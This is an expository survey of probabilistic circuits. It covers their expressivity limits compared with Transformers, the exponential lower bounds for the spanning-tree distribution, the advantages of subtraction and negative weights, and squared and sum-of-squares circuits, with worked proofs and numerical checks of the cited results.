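Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) ask in *The Expressivity Boundary of Probabilistic Circuits* why probabilistic circuits predict text less well than Transformers, the neural networks behind current large language models. They identify two limits. One comes from how a circuit turns its internal state into a prediction, and would exist even without a vtree. The other comes from the vtree.

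A circuit predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) with a mixture of a fixed set of distributions, and the context affects only the mixture weights. If a mixture gives a token a probability above ½, at least one of its components must too, and each component can do this for only one token. A circuit with eight components at a position can therefore give a probability above ½ to at most eight tokens there, across all contexts.

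A Transformer computes a score for each token by multiplying a hidden vector by a vector for that token. It then applies softmax, which exponentiates the scores and rescales them to add up to 1. Even with two-dimensional vectors, this can give any token almost all the probability, provided the token vectors lie around a circle and the hidden vector is long and points at that token's vector.

To measure the effect, Zhao and colleagues swapped the output layers of the two kinds of model. They compared a hidden Markov model with a "Logit-HMM", which feeds the logarithms of its state probabilities into a softmax layer. They also compared a two-layer Transformer with a "Prob-Transformer", which predicts with a mixture. The test data were:

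- English words with a vocabulary of 54 characters, where the model predicts the last character;
- the Penn Treebank, a standard text collection, with 17,736 training sequences of 64 tokens;
- part of WikiText-103, with 200,000 training sequences of 128 tokens.

On the two text datasets, the models had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and between 8 and 128 hidden states or dimensions. Softmax gave a lower loss than the mixture for both kinds of model on all three datasets. The Logit-HMM roughly matched the Transformer on the Penn Treebank, but the Transformer did better on WikiText.

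The comparison between the two Transformers is cleaner, because both have 13.27 million parameters at the largest setting. The Logit-HMM has 12.93 million parameters and the ordinary hidden Markov model only 6.45 million, so part of the Logit-HMM's improvement may come from its size. The Logit-HMM also isn't a probabilistic circuit, because logarithms and softmax aren't sums or products, so it can't compute marginals in one pass, the ability that makes circuits useful.

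### Routing information through a fixed tree

Zhao and colleagues study the effect of the vtree through separation rank, another name for the rank of the value matrix under a partition of the variables into A and B. Their first theorem covers structured circuits with T variables whose nodes at any one vtree node compute at most d linearly independent functions. It states that for some partition aligned with the vtree, the logarithm of the separation rank is Õ(T log d). For a Transformer of embedding dimension d, they cite Õ(d log d) for the same quantity, and they conclude that circuits can match Transformers because T and d are usually of similar size.

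The proof gives only an upper bound on the rank, though. It divides A into the largest subtrees of the vtree that lie entirely inside A, and shows that the rank is at most the product of their dimensions, each at most d. A circuit need not have high rank, since a product of independent distributions has rank 1 under every partition.

By the same argument, if A consists of all the variables below one vtree node, there is only one subtree, so the rank is at most d. The rank can be much higher only if A consists of many separate subtrees, for example one variable from each pair of siblings. A circuit that follows the vtree can therefore represent many strong dependencies between siblings, but few between distant parts of the tree.

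Zhao and colleagues tested this on two kinds of random sequence. In adjacent copying, each token appears twice in a row, as in a₁a₁a₂a₂. In distant copying, the second half of the sequence repeats the first, as in a₁a₂a₁a₂. They trained structured circuits with the same balanced vtree but different orders of the positions at its leaves. One order makes neighbouring tokens siblings, and the other makes each token in the first half a sibling of its copy in the second. The comparison model was a five-layer Transformer with about 4.09 million parameters and a context of 32 tokens. The losses are average negative log-likelihoods per token, so lower is better:

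| Data | Circuit pairing neighbours | Circuit pairing the two halves | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjacent copying | 3.158 | 6.283 | 3.018 |
| Distant copying | 6.297 | 3.144 | 3.018 |

A vocabulary of 512 tokens would explain these numbers. Guessing uniformly would then give a loss of ln 512, or about 6.238. In a sequence of 32 tokens, a perfect model would have this loss on 15 of the 31 tokens it predicts and no loss on the 16 copies, for an average of about 3.018. On this reading, the Transformer is almost perfect, the matched circuits are close behind, and the mismatched ones do no better than guessing. (The paper describes the loss for distant copying as covering only the second half. A perfect model would then score about zero, so the reported figures probably cover the whole sequence.)

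In both mismatched cases, the root of the vtree separates all 16 tokens from their copies. With 512 possible tokens, an exact circuit would need 512¹⁶ terms at the root, or about 2 × 10⁴³. In the matched cases, each token and its copy are siblings, so 512 terms per pair are enough.

Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that no single vtree can suit both patterns is too strong for these two datasets. Under either pattern, the copies of tokens 1, 2, 17 and 18 stay within that block of four, and the other tokens form similar blocks. A vtree that keeps each block together needs at most 512² terms per block, so one structured circuit with about six million nodes could represent both patterns exactly. Shifted equality is a better example of the limits of a single vtree, because it has n patterns and every vtree is bad for at least one of them.

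### Combining circuits with different vtrees

The paper's second theorem states that some functions have polynomial-size decomposable circuits but no polynomial-size structured ones. Suppose functions A and B each have a small structured circuit, but no vtree allows small circuits for both. Let F equal A if an extra bit s is 1, and B if s is 0. F has a small decomposable circuit that branches on s and uses a different vtree on each side. If F also had a small structured circuit, fixing s to 1 would give a small circuit for A, and fixing s to 0 would give one for B on the same vtree, which contradicts the assumption.

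The row and column functions on an m × m grid from the start of this section are an example of the pair that the theorem assumes exists. A row or column is mixed under a partition if it has bits in both parts. Each mixed row doubles the rank of A, and each mixed column doubles the rank of B. If one row lies entirely in the first part and another entirely in the second, every column is mixed. Otherwise, all the unmixed rows lie in the same part. One part of a balanced partition can hold at most 2m/3 whole rows, so at least m/3 rows are mixed. On any vtree, either A or B therefore needs at least 2^(m/3) nodes, which is about a billion for m = 90.

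*A Quantum Information Theoretic Approach to Tractable Probabilistic Models* (2025) credits this conclusion, that dropping the shared structure can save an exponential number of nodes, to Pipatsrisawat and Darwiche's 2008 paper.

Zhao and colleagues then tested whether combining vtrees helps in practice, by joining several structured circuits with a sum at the root. They either trained the components separately first or trained the whole mixture from scratch. The data were an equal mix of the two copying tasks, the Penn Treebank with a vocabulary of 10,000, and UD-ATIS, a collection of short English sentences with a vocabulary of 2,000. The test losses were:

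| Data | Best single vtree | Mixture, components trained first | Mixture trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed copying | 6.219 | 5.431 | 6.117 |
| UD-ATIS | 6.975 | 6.779 | 6.755 |
| Penn Treebank | 6.527 | 6.527 | 6.531 |

The mixture helped most on the copying tasks, but even there it did much worse than it could have. Giving two models equal weight adds at most about ln 2 to the loss on a whole sequence, or roughly 0.02 per token, so combining the two matched circuits from the earlier experiment should give a loss of about 3.17, not 5.431. The components in this mixture must have been much weaker, or the loss must have been measured differently.

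The results on real text are weak evidence about routing, because the output layer could also explain them. The Penn Treebank circuits had only eight channels per component, so a single circuit could give a probability above ½ to at most eight different tokens at each position. Even the mixture of nine such circuits could do so for at most 72 of the 10,000 tokens. The UD-ATIS circuits had four channels and trained for only three passes through the data. Their best loss is equivalent to guessing uniformly among about 860 of the 2,000 tokens.

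Another experiment avoids this problem by restricting routing in Transformers, which keep their softmax output. Zhao and colleagues forced the attention mechanism, which normally decides from the input which tokens to combine, to follow a fixed tree. In these small models, fixing the routing raised the loss only slightly on real text. On the Penn Treebank, the loss rose from 3.818 to 3.827 (about 0.2%) with a tree suited to adjacent copying and to 3.871 (about 1.4%) with one suited to distant copying. On the mixed copying data, it rose from 3.077 to 3.312 and 3.154, respectively, but both increases are smaller than the reported spread of 0.461 between runs.

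## A distribution with easy marginals and no small monotone circuit

Some distributions with easy marginals need exponentially large circuits even when every product may split its variables differently. Martens and Medabalimi used one such distribution, the uniform distribution on spanning trees, as an example against the 2011 speculation.

A spanning tree of a graph is a set of edges that connects all the vertices without forming a cycle. The complete graph on m vertices has an edge between every two vertices, so it has n = m(m − 1)/2 edges. The distribution is uniform over the spanning trees of this graph, with one binary variable per edge, equal to 1 if the edge is in the tree. By Cayley's formula, there are m^(m−2) spanning trees. For m = 4, 16 of the 64 sets of edges are spanning trees.

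### Marginals from a determinant

To compute a marginal, we count the trees that agree with the known edges and divide by m^(m−2). We can count these trees with the matrix-tree theorem, which uses the Laplacian, a matrix with one row and one column per vertex. Each vertex's diagonal entry is the number of edges at that vertex, and the entry for two different vertices is minus the number of edges between them. If we delete the row and column of any one vertex, the determinant of the remaining matrix is the number of spanning trees.

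For three vertices, the remaining rows are (2, −1) and (−1, 2), and the determinant is 4 − 1 = 3. For four vertices, they are (3, −1, −1), (−1, 3, −1) and (−1, −1, 3), and the determinant is 16.

Suppose the graph has four vertices, and we know that the tree contains the edge 12 but not the edge 34. We merge vertices 1 and 2 and delete the edge 34. The merged vertex then has two edges to vertex 3 and two to vertex 4. Without the merged vertex's row and column, the Laplacian has rows (2, 0) and (0, 2). Its determinant is 4, so four trees agree with what we know, and the probability is 4/16 = ¼. If we know only that the tree contains 12, the rows are (3, −1) and (−1, 3), the determinant is 8, and the probability is ½. This is correct, because every tree uses three of the six edges and each edge is equally likely to be used.

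The same method works for any set of known edges. If the edges known to be present form a cycle, the probability is zero. Otherwise we merge the vertices they connect, delete the edges known to be absent, and drop any unknown edge inside a merged group, since it would close a cycle. Computing a determinant takes about as long as multiplying two matrices, which Martens and Medabalimi put at O(m^2.38) operations, or O(n^1.19). Even Gaussian elimination takes only about 320,000 multiplications for 100 vertices, although there are 10^196 trees.

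Determinants involve subtraction, as in 4 − 1 above, so a monotone circuit can't copy this calculation. It might still compute the distribution some other way, and ruling that out takes a proof.

### Triangles divided between two factors

The decomposition theorem turns a circuit of size s into a sum of at most s² terms g(Y)h(Z). In each term, Y and Z form a balanced partition of the edges, and the term is zero on every set of edges that isn't a tree. Martens and Medabalimi show that such a term can be positive on only a tiny share of the trees, so covering all the trees takes many terms and therefore a large circuit.

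For a given term, colour the edges in Y red and those in Z blue. Consider a triangle with two red edges, a and b, and one blue edge, c. Suppose the term is positive on one tree that contains a and b, and on another that contains c. Then it is also positive on the set made of the first tree's red edges and the second tree's blue edges. But that set contains the triangle, so it isn't a tree, and the term must be zero on it. The term must therefore be zero either on all trees that contain both a and b, or on all trees that contain c. The same holds with the colours exchanged, so every two-coloured triangle restricts the term in this way.

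On four vertices, let the three edges at vertex 4 be red and the other three blue. Three of the four triangles then have two colours. The best single term allows exactly one red edge and two blue ones, which covers 3 × 3 = 9 of the 16 trees. Covering the other seven takes four more terms. So a single term can cover more than half of the trees when m is small, and the share shrinks only because the number of restrictions grows.

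To count the two-coloured triangles, Martens and Medabalimi bound the number of single-coloured ones. By a theorem of Fisher, a graph with e edges has at most (√2/3)e^(3/2) triangles. Applying this to the red and blue edges separately gives at most 0.74m³/6 single-coloured triangles, and the worst case occurs when one colour has exactly a third of the edges. For m ≥ 20, the complete graph has at least 0.84m³/6 triangles in total, so at least m³/60 of them have two colours.

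The proof must still show that few trees satisfy m³/60 restrictions at once. It uses a method by Aldous for drawing a uniformly random spanning tree. A walk starts at a random vertex and keeps jumping to a random vertex. Whenever the walk reaches a vertex for the first time, the edge it just travelled is added to the tree. The walk stops once it has visited every vertex. On four vertices, the walk 2, 4, 2, 1, 3 produces the tree with edges 24, 12 and 13.

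We divide the walk into stages of three vertices. If a stage visits u, v and w in that order, and v and w are both new, the tree contains the edges uv and vw. Each two-coloured triangle has at least two orderings of its vertices for which these two edges break its restriction. If there are C such triangles, then at least 2C of the m³ possible stages break a restriction whenever v and w are new.

After i stages the walk has visited at most 3i vertices, which spoils at most 6im² of the m³ triples. During the first C/(6m²) stages, at least C fatal triples thus remain available, so each stage breaks a restriction with probability at least C/m³, whatever happened before. The probability that a random tree satisfies every restriction is at most

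(1 − C/m³)^(C/(6m²)).

With C = m³/60, this is (59/60)^(m/360), which is less than 2^(−m/15120). Each term covers at most this share of the trees, so the sum has at least 2^(m/15120) terms. It also has at most s² terms, so the circuit has at least 2^(m/30240) nodes.

The theorem also rules out a sequence of circuits, all smaller than this bound, whose outputs converge to the distribution. Infinitely many circuits in such a sequence decompose into the same number of terms with the same partitions. After rescaling, the factors of these terms have a convergent subsequence, and the limits give a short sum for the distribution itself, which the coverage argument rules out. This does not apply to circuits with a fixed small error, which need a different argument.

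### How large the bound is

The constant 30,240 makes the bound useless for circuits of practical size. The bound reaches 2²⁰, or about one million nodes, only at m = 604,800, when the distribution has about 1.8 × 10¹¹ variables. A circuit whose output depends on n variables needs at least n leaves, and the theorem improves on this trivial bound only when m is at least about 1.2 million.

Martens and Medabalimi expected that a tighter analysis would lower the constant substantially, and part of that improvement is easy to get. Their count of m³/60 two-coloured triangles has to hold for graphs with as few as 20 vertices. For large m, the same count gives about m³/23, which lowers the constant from 15,120 to about 2,100. The bound then overtakes the trivial one at about 140,000 vertices instead of 1.2 million, which is still far from practical.

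The rate of growth, on the other hand, is right. There is a monotone circuit with on the order of 3^m nodes, which builds trees on larger and larger sets of vertices. Let T(S) be the sum over all trees on a vertex set S, let r be the lowest-numbered vertex in S, and let q be the next. Removing r breaks a tree into branches. If U is the branch that contains q, then

T(S) = the sum over all possible U of T(S \ U) · (x_rv summed over all v in U) · T(U).

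For three vertices, this gives x₁₂x₁₃ + (x₁₂ + x₁₃)x₂₃, which contains each of the three trees once. To make the circuit smooth, each product also needs the negated leaves of the edges it omits. For 20 vertices, the circuit has fewer than a billion nodes, although there are 2.6 × 10²³ trees. The smallest circuit for spanning trees therefore has between 2^(m/30240) and about 3^m nodes, both exponential in m.

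This bound refutes the 2011 speculation as a statement about all distributions, because 2^(m/30240) eventually exceeds any fixed power of n despite the large constant. The refutation does not depend on an unproved assumption such as P ≠ #P. However, the theorem does not show that a sum-product network for the spanning trees of a 50-vertex graph must be large. That would require a bound with better constants.

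### Directed trees and the result of 1982

Complexity theorists studied the spanning-tree polynomial long before sum-product networks existed. It has one monomial per spanning tree, so for three vertices it is x₁₂x₁₃ + x₁₂x₂₃ + x₁₃x₂₃. Setting every negated leaf to 1 turns a circuit for the distribution into a monotone circuit for this polynomial, up to a constant factor. A size lower bound for the polynomial therefore also applies to the distribution.

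Jerrum and Snir's *Some Exact Complexity Results for Straight-Line Computations over Semirings* (1982) showed that subtraction can make arithmetic computations exponentially faster. One of their examples was the polynomial for directed spanning trees, in which every edge points towards vertex 1. In *Strongly Exponential Separation Between Monotone VP and Monotone VNP* (2020), Srinivasan credits them with the idea of bounding circuit size by how many monomials each term can cover.

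In a directed tree, every vertex except vertex 1 has exactly one parent, and the variable x_ij is 1 if j is the parent of i. Each term in the decomposition divides these m − 1 vertices into two groups of balanced size. One factor covers the parent choices for the first group, and the other covers those for the second. Let i be a vertex in the first group and j a vertex in the second. If the term allowed both j as the parent of i and i as the parent of j, it would include a combination with both edges, which form a cycle. The term can therefore allow at most one of the two.

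There are (m − 1)² options and at least 2(m − 1)²/9 pairs of vertices from different groups, so at most seven ninths of the options remain. The number of trees is at most the product of the numbers of options left at each vertex, which is largest when the options are spread evenly. A term therefore covers at most (7(m − 1)/9)^(m−1) of the m^(m−2) trees, and the sum needs at least (9/7)^(m−1)/m terms. According to *Greedy Can Beat Pure Dynamic Programming* (Jukna and Seiwert, 2018), Jerrum and Snir's original argument has ¾ in place of 7/9.

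The directed bound becomes large at far fewer vertices than the undirected one. For circuits whose nodes have two children, it passes one million nodes at 74 vertices and 5,329 variables. The marginals are just as easy to compute, because a version of the matrix-tree theorem counts directed trees. A result almost thirty years older than the speculation therefore already implied a counterexample to it, with much better constants than the one from 2014.

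The directed bound doesn't carry over to undirected trees because, as Jukna and Seiwert point out, x_ij and x_ji are then the same variable, so they no longer conflict. The shortest cycle in an undirected graph is a triangle, so Martens and Medabalimi need triangles and a more wasteful count. Jukna and Seiwert instead considered only trees made of stars whose centres lie on a path, and obtained a bound of 2^Ω(√m).

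This is weaker than Martens and Medabalimi's 2^Ω(m), which Jukna and Seiwert don't cite. The earlier theorem applies to Jukna and Seiwert's polynomial. A monotone circuit can't cancel terms that contain a squared variable, so its products must already have disjoint scopes, and making it smooth increases its size only polynomially. *Approximation Limitations of Pure Dynamic Programming* (2020) still gave 2^Ω(√m) as the bound for undirected trees.

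Jukna and Seiwert were interested in algorithms. If we replace addition with minimum and multiplication with addition, a monotone circuit for the spanning-tree polynomial computes the weight of a minimum spanning tree. These circuits describe dynamic programming algorithms that use only minimum and addition. Kruskal's greedy algorithm finds a minimum spanning tree in O(m² log m) steps by repeatedly adding the lightest edge that doesn't close a cycle, but these dynamic programs need exponentially many steps.

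### Expander graphs and a version without zeros

On a complete graph, the number of variables, n, grows with the square of the number of vertices, m, so a bound of 2^Ω(m) is only 2^Ω(√n). Chattopadhyay, Datta and colleagues (2021), in *Monotone Complexity of Spanning Tree Polynomial Re-visited*, improved this to 2^Ω(n). They used directed trees on expander graphs in which every vertex has the same fixed number of neighbours, d, so n is at most dm.

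Their proof extends the directed argument above by using an expander graph. However a term divides the vertices into two groups, a fixed share of all edges runs between the groups, and each of these edges removes one of the term's options. The matrix-tree theorem shows that the graph still has close to d^(m−1) spanning trees, so every term covers an exponentially small share of them. Others had been proving 2^Ω(n) bounds for monotone circuits since the 1980s, but for polynomials that aren't known to have small circuits even with subtraction. This was the first such bound for a polynomial that does have small circuits with subtraction.

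The constants are again loose. The written proof requires d to be at least 10⁸, but expanders with the best possible spread of edges would need far fewer neighbours per vertex.

Coverage bounds become trivial once every state has positive probability. The second theorem in the same paper addresses this weakness. It starts with the uniform distribution over all ways to assign each vertex other than vertex 1 a parent from among the m vertices, itself included. A single product of m − 1 sums computes this distribution. The weight of every assignment that forms a tree is then multiplied by 1 + ε. Chattopadhyay and colleagues prove that computing the new distribution exactly takes a monotone circuit of size 2^Ω(m), even if ε is as small as 2^(−ηm) for a certain constant η > 0.

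Since no combination has weight zero, the proof has to compare weights instead of supports. It uses a graph with two parallel lanes and a series of crossings. A path switches lanes at crossing i only if two bits, xᵢ and yᵢ, are both 1. One factor of the term depends on xᵢ and the other on yᵢ. At the end, one lane leads to the root and the other leads back to the start, so the edges form a tree exactly when the number of switches is odd. By a classical result, two parties who each know only their own bits can hardly do better than chance at guessing whether this number is odd. Each term thus puts almost equal weight on trees and non-trees, and it takes exponentially many terms to give trees even a tiny surplus. Because terms may use different partitions, the proof places the lanes at random among the vertices so that the argument works for every balanced partition at once.

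Only one in m combinations is a tree, so the new distribution is within total variation distance ε/m of the original. A distribution can therefore require an exponentially large circuit and still be almost indistinguishable from one with a tiny circuit.

### Simpler examples and more natural ones

Martens and Medabalimi called their own example somewhat complicated and asked whether there was a simpler one. They also asked whether the limitation matters, or whether most natural distributions are "of a fundamentally different character", and whether sum-product networks have a natural extension that could represent distributions like their example. One possible extension is to allow division, since *Subtraction-Free Complexity, Cluster Transformations, and Spanning Trees* (Fomin, Grigoriev and Koshevoy, 2013) gives efficient algorithms for spanning trees that add, multiply and divide but never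 subtract.

A simpler example follows from a polynomial in Cavalar, Fabris and colleagues (2025), *Negations are powerful even in small depth*. The distribution is over sets of vertices in an expander graph, and each set has probability proportional to (e − 1)², where e is the number of edges with both ends in the set. On a triangle, the full set has weight 4, each pair has weight 0, and each single vertex and the empty set have weight 1.

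We can compute marginals here without a determinant. Let the bit aᵥ be 1 if the set contains v and 0 otherwise. Then e is the sum of aᵤaᵥ over all edges uv. Expanding (e − 1)² gives a polynomial number of terms, each a product of at most four bits, and we can sum each term directly over the unknown bits. However, every monotone circuit for the polynomial has size 2^Ω(n), and a smooth and decomposable circuit for the distribution is essentially such a circuit.

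This answers the question about simplicity but not the one about natural distributions. (e − 1)² is an unlikely model of data, and the proof depends on the weight being zero when e = 1. The spanning-tree distribution is more familiar, but it is also unusual in that whether an edge is allowed can depend on every other edge in the graph, because a cycle may pass through any number of vertices.

This dependence is much easier to handle on graphs that are close to a path, as measured by the pathwidth k, which is 1 for a path, 2 for a ladder and m − 1 for the complete graph. A circuit can process such a graph from one end to the other and keep track only of which vertices at the current position are already connected. Kluk and Nederlof (2025), in *Lower bounds on pure dynamic programming for connectivity problems*, note that this method gives circuits of size k^O(k) · N for directed spanning trees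 on a graph with N vertices. Spanning trees of a ladder therefore have circuits of linear size. Kluk and Nederlof also prove that some graphs of pathwidth k, with polynomially many vertices in k, need circuits with 2^Ω(k log log k) nodes. They prove this for circuits that compute the minimum-weight tree, and the bound also holds for monotone arithmetic circuits.

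## What subtraction saves

Marginals of the spanning-tree distribution are easy to compute because they can be written in terms of determinants, which are easy to compute but involve subtraction. A circuit that allows negative weights can represent this distribution in polynomial size, and one upward pass still computes any marginal.

### Marginals with negative weights

Suppose a circuit expands into a polynomial in its leaves in which every monomial contains exactly one of xᵢ and ¬xᵢ for each variable. Each monomial then corresponds to one state, and its coefficient is the probability of that state. If we set both leaves of every unknown variable to 1, only the monomials for states that agree with the known values remain. The output is the sum of their coefficients, which is the marginal.

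This argument works for coefficients of either sign. Agarwal and Bläser (2024) point out in *Probabilistic Generating Circuits—Demystified* that it doesn't need decomposability either, because only the polynomial at the root matters. The nodes below may compute polynomials with squared variables if subtraction cancels those terms before the root. A monotone circuit can't cancel them, so its products must be decomposable anyway.

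Determinants make use of this freedom. For the matrix with rows (a, b, c), (p, q, r) and (u, v, w), elimination gives

(aq − bp)(aw − cu) − (ar − cp)(av − bu) = a · det.

The first product isn't decomposable, since both its factors contain a. When we expand the left side, the term bcpu appears in both products and cancels. Every remaining term is a multiple of a, and dividing by a leaves the determinant, in which no variable is squared. Strassen proved in 1973 that circuits for polynomials can avoid division with a modest increase in size. An m × m determinant therefore has a polynomial-size circuit that only adds, subtracts and multiplies, even though the determinant has m! monomials, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for m = 20.

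Nobody knows whether a small decomposable circuit could do the same. *The Limits of Tractable Marginalization* (Broadrick, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) lists this as an open question and therefore defines its circuits by the polynomial at the root.

### One subtraction is enough

Valiant proved in 1980 that subtraction can make circuits exponentially smaller. As Cavalar and colleagues recount, he found polynomials in n variables with only positive coefficients that have polynomial-size circuits but need monotone circuits of size 2^Ω(√n). He also showed that one subtraction is always enough.

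To move all the subtraction to the root, we replace each node by two monotone nodes, p and q, whose difference is the original value. At a sum, we add the positive and negative contributions separately. At a product, we use

(p − q)(p′ − q′) = (pp′ + qq′) − (pq′ + qp′).

Each two-child product becomes four products and two sums, so the circuit grows at most about sixfold. The scopes stay the same, so a decomposable circuit remains decomposable. So any distribution with a small decomposable circuit with subtraction can be written as the difference of two monotone circuits of similar size.

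Cavalar and colleagues showed in December 2025 that even a very shallow circuit with one subtraction can be exponentially smaller than every monotone circuit. Their polynomial is the one behind the simple distribution from the previous section, where a set of vertices has weight (e − 1)² and e is the number of edges with both ends in the set. An edge is either inside the set or not, so

(e − 1)² = 1 + 2 · (the number of pairs of edges inside the set) − e.

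For each edge uv, the circuit needs one product, which multiplies xᵤxᵥ by (xᵢ + ¬xᵢ) for every other vertex i. Each pair of edges needs a similar product. The positive and negative parts are therefore both flat mixtures, with 11,326 products in total on a graph with 100 vertices and 150 edges. In general the circuit has size O(n³), and it is smooth, decomposable and compatible with any vtree. But every monotone circuit for the polynomial has size 2^Ω(n), whatever its depth and however it splits the variables.

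No larger gap is possible, up to the constant in the exponent, because a lookup table also has exponential size. In 2021, Chattopadhyay, Datta and Mukhopadhyay proved a lower bound of about 2^(n^(1/4)) for a polynomial with equally shallow circuits. De Colnet and Mengel asked that year whether subtraction makes decomposable circuits more succinct, and the new theorem answers this question.

A simpler version of the function shows why monotone circuits need so many terms. Let x and y be two lists of m bits, let e be the number of positions where both have a 1, and let the weight again be (e − 1)². We split the x bits from the y bits. In a monotone circuit, the support of each term is a rectangle that contains no pair with e = 1. There are 3^m pairs with e = 0, since each position can be 00, 01 or 10. Such a rectangle can contain at most 2^m of them, by a theorem that goes back to Razborov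 and was later given a short proof by Kaibel and Weltge.

The proof removes one position at a time. Take two shorter lists with no shared 1. If the rectangle allowed both 01 and 10 in the last position, it would also contain the pair ending in 11, which has e = 1. So at most two of 00, 01 and 10 are possible. Form two rectangles of shorter lists, one from the pairs in which y ends in 0 and one from those in which x ends in 0. Neither contains a pair with exactly one shared 1. If a pair of shorter lists has k extensions with e = 0 in the original rectangle, it appears in at least k of the two new ones. The maximum number of pairs with e = 0 therefore at most doubles with each position, which gives the bound 2^m.

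A monotone circuit that follows this split needs at least (3/2)^m terms, or about 37 billion for m = 60. With subtraction, 1,831 products are enough. If the vtree put each xᵢ next to yᵢ, a monotone circuit could stay small by counting the shared 1s as it goes. The expander graph in Cavalar and colleagues' version prevents this, since every balanced partition separates the ends of many edges.

### Deterministic circuits gain nothing

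De Colnet and Mengel's Lemma 10 states that if a deterministic circuit computes a non-negative function, we can make all its negative constants positive without changing the function.

To prove this, we replace every constant in the circuit by its absolute value. On any fixed input, the value v of each node then becomes |v|, which we can check by working up from the leaves. At a product, this follows from |ab| = |a||b|. At a sum, at most one child is non-zero, so nothing cancels and the sum becomes the absolute value of that one term. The root was already non-negative, so its value stays the same. Each node is zero on the same inputs as before, so the new circuit is still deterministic. It is also monotone and has the same graph.

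The circuit x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ shows where the proof uses determinism. At (1,1) its three terms are 1, 1 and −2, which add up to 0, but their absolute values add up to 4.

A circuit that uses subtraction to be smaller than any equivalent monotone circuit can't be deterministic. Marginals are easy to compute with such a circuit, but it lacks the determinism that makes the most probable state easy to find.

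### Keeping the output non-negative

A monotone circuit can't output a negative probability, but a circuit with negative weights can, so its builder has to rule this out. Checking a finished circuit for negative outputs is intractable in general. Let P be one of the naive Bayes mixtures from the section on determinism, and let t be a number between 0 and 1. The circuit t − P is non-negative everywhere exactly when no state has a probability above t. Deciding whether some state has a probability above t is NP-complete, so we can't expect an efficient test even for a flat mixture with a single subtraction.

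Agarwal and Bläser reach the same conclusion from earlier work on a related model. They also prove that testing whether a circuit computes a probability distribution is NP-hard. A randomised algorithm can efficiently check whether the polynomial has the right form for marginals, so the difficulty lies in checking the signs.

In practice, people avoid the test by using models whose output can't be negative. A squared circuit starts with a circuit c that may output negative numbers, and gives each state a probability proportional to c². To compute marginals, we multiply c by itself, which produces a circuit of size O(|c|²) but requires c to be structured. *Sum of Squares Circuits* (Loconte, Mengel and Vergari, 2024) reports an earlier proof that squared circuits can be exponentially smaller than structured monotone ones. The separating function is again (e − 1)². Its squared circuit only needs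 c = 1 − e, which has one product per edge and one more for the constant. Cavalar and colleagues' theorem implies that the gap remains even if the monotone circuit doesn't have to be structured.

### A sum that is hard to write as a square

Squaring can also make a circuit exponentially larger. In *On the Relationship Between Monotone and Squared Probabilistic Circuits*, Wang and Van den Broeck prove this with the function

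f = 1 + V₀ + 2V₁ + 4V₂ + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹Vₙ₋₁,

which reads n bits as a binary number and adds 1. It has a monotone structured circuit with about seven nodes per bit. A squared circuit for f needs a circuit c that outputs √f or −√f at every state, and every structured circuit of this kind is exponentially large, whichever signs it uses.

The lower bound uses the rank of c's value matrix and the square roots of primes. For any balanced partition, if the bits in one part contribute a to the number and those in the other contribute b, the entry of f is 1 + a + b. Each number from 1 to 2ⁿ occurs exactly once. We sort the rows by a and the columns by b, so the numbers increase downwards and to the right. The value matrix of c contains the square roots of these numbers, with unknown signs.

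Suppose we can choose k rows and k columns so that the diagonal entries of f in the resulting k × k matrix are all prime. The last of them, p, is the largest number in this matrix, so it divides none of the others. The determinant of the matrix of square roots is ±√p times the determinant of its first k − 1 rows and columns, plus terms that don't involve √p. Adding, multiplying and dividing square roots of numbers not divisible by p cannot produce √p, so the full determinant is non-zero if the smaller one is. By induction, the rank of c's value matrix is at least k.

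To find a large k, we look along the diagonals of the full matrix. About one in 0.7n of the numbers up to 2ⁿ is prime, and a balanced partition gives a matrix with at least 2^(n/3) rows and columns. On average, a diagonal contains at least 2^(n/3)/(1.4n) primes, so some diagonal contains at least that many. For n = 90, c therefore needs more than eight million nodes if each has two children, while the monotone circuit needs about 630.

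Loconte and colleagues independently proved the same separation with a similar function. Monotone structured circuits and squared circuits are therefore incomparable, meaning that each can be exponentially smaller than the other for some functions.

This weakness of squared circuits is easy to repair by adding squares. A bit equals its own square, so f is the sum of the n + 1 squares 1², V₀², (√2V₁)², (2V₂)² and so on. Loconte and colleagues define sum-of-squares circuits, which add several squared circuits with the same vtree. To show that these can be exponentially smaller than both structured monotone circuits and squared circuits, they use selector bits to combine a function that is hard for monotone circuits with one that is hard for squared circuits. The combined function of d variables has a sum-of-squares circuit of size O(d³). Fixing the selector bits recovers either original function,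 so the other two kinds of circuit both need size 2^Ω(√d).

Complex weights help for the same reason. The squared absolute value of a complex number is the square of its real part plus the square of its imaginary part, so a squared circuit with complex weights is a sum of two squares. Wang and Van den Broeck's "Inception PCs" use complex weights and add terms both before and after squaring. In experiments on tables and images, including reduced versions of ImageNet, these circuits could outperform both monotone and squared ones.

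If we also allow one square to be subtracted from another, we get every structured circuit f, because

f = ¼(f + 1)² − ¼(f − 1)².

But then the form no longer guarantees a non-negative output.

### Probabilities as coefficients

Determinants also define determinantal point processes, a popular family of distributions that tend to give higher probability to varied selections. Such a process chooses a subset S of a collection with probability proportional to the determinant of L_S, where L is a matrix of similarities between the items and L_S keeps only the rows and columns of the items in S. For two items with similarity 0.8, L has rows (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1). The empty set and the two single items each have weight 1, while choosing both items has weight 1 − 0.64 = 0.36. If the similarity were 0, this weight would also be 1.

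*Probabilistic Generating Circuits* (2021), by Zhang, Juba and Van den Broeck, introduced a model that covers both these processes and ordinary probabilistic circuits. A generating circuit computes a polynomial whose coefficients are the probabilities. For the two items, this is

(1 + z₁ + z₂ + 0.36z₁z₂)/3.36.

In general, the numerator for a determinantal point process is det(I + LZ), where I is the identity matrix and Z is a diagonal matrix of the variables. It therefore has a polynomial-size circuit.

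To compute a marginal, we set each item's variable to a symbol t if the item is known to be chosen, 0 if it is known to be absent, and 1 otherwise. If k items are known to be chosen, the marginal is the coefficient of tᵏ. For the probability that the first item is chosen, the polynomial becomes (2 + 1.36t)/3.36, and the coefficient of t is 1.36/3.36, or about 0.40.

Storing probabilities as coefficients looked like the source of the model's power, but Agarwal and Bläser traced it to the negative weights. They replace each zᵢ with xᵢ/¬xᵢ and multiply the result by all the ¬xᵢ. The polynomial above becomes

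(¬x₁¬x₂ + x₁¬x₂ + ¬x₁x₂ + 0.36x₁x₂)/3.36,

which is what a probabilistic circuit for the same distribution computes. Strassen's method then removes the divisions. A generating circuit of size s for n binary variables becomes a circuit with negative weights of size O(sn). The same conversion turns a determinant for spanning trees into a circuit for the spanning-tree distribution.

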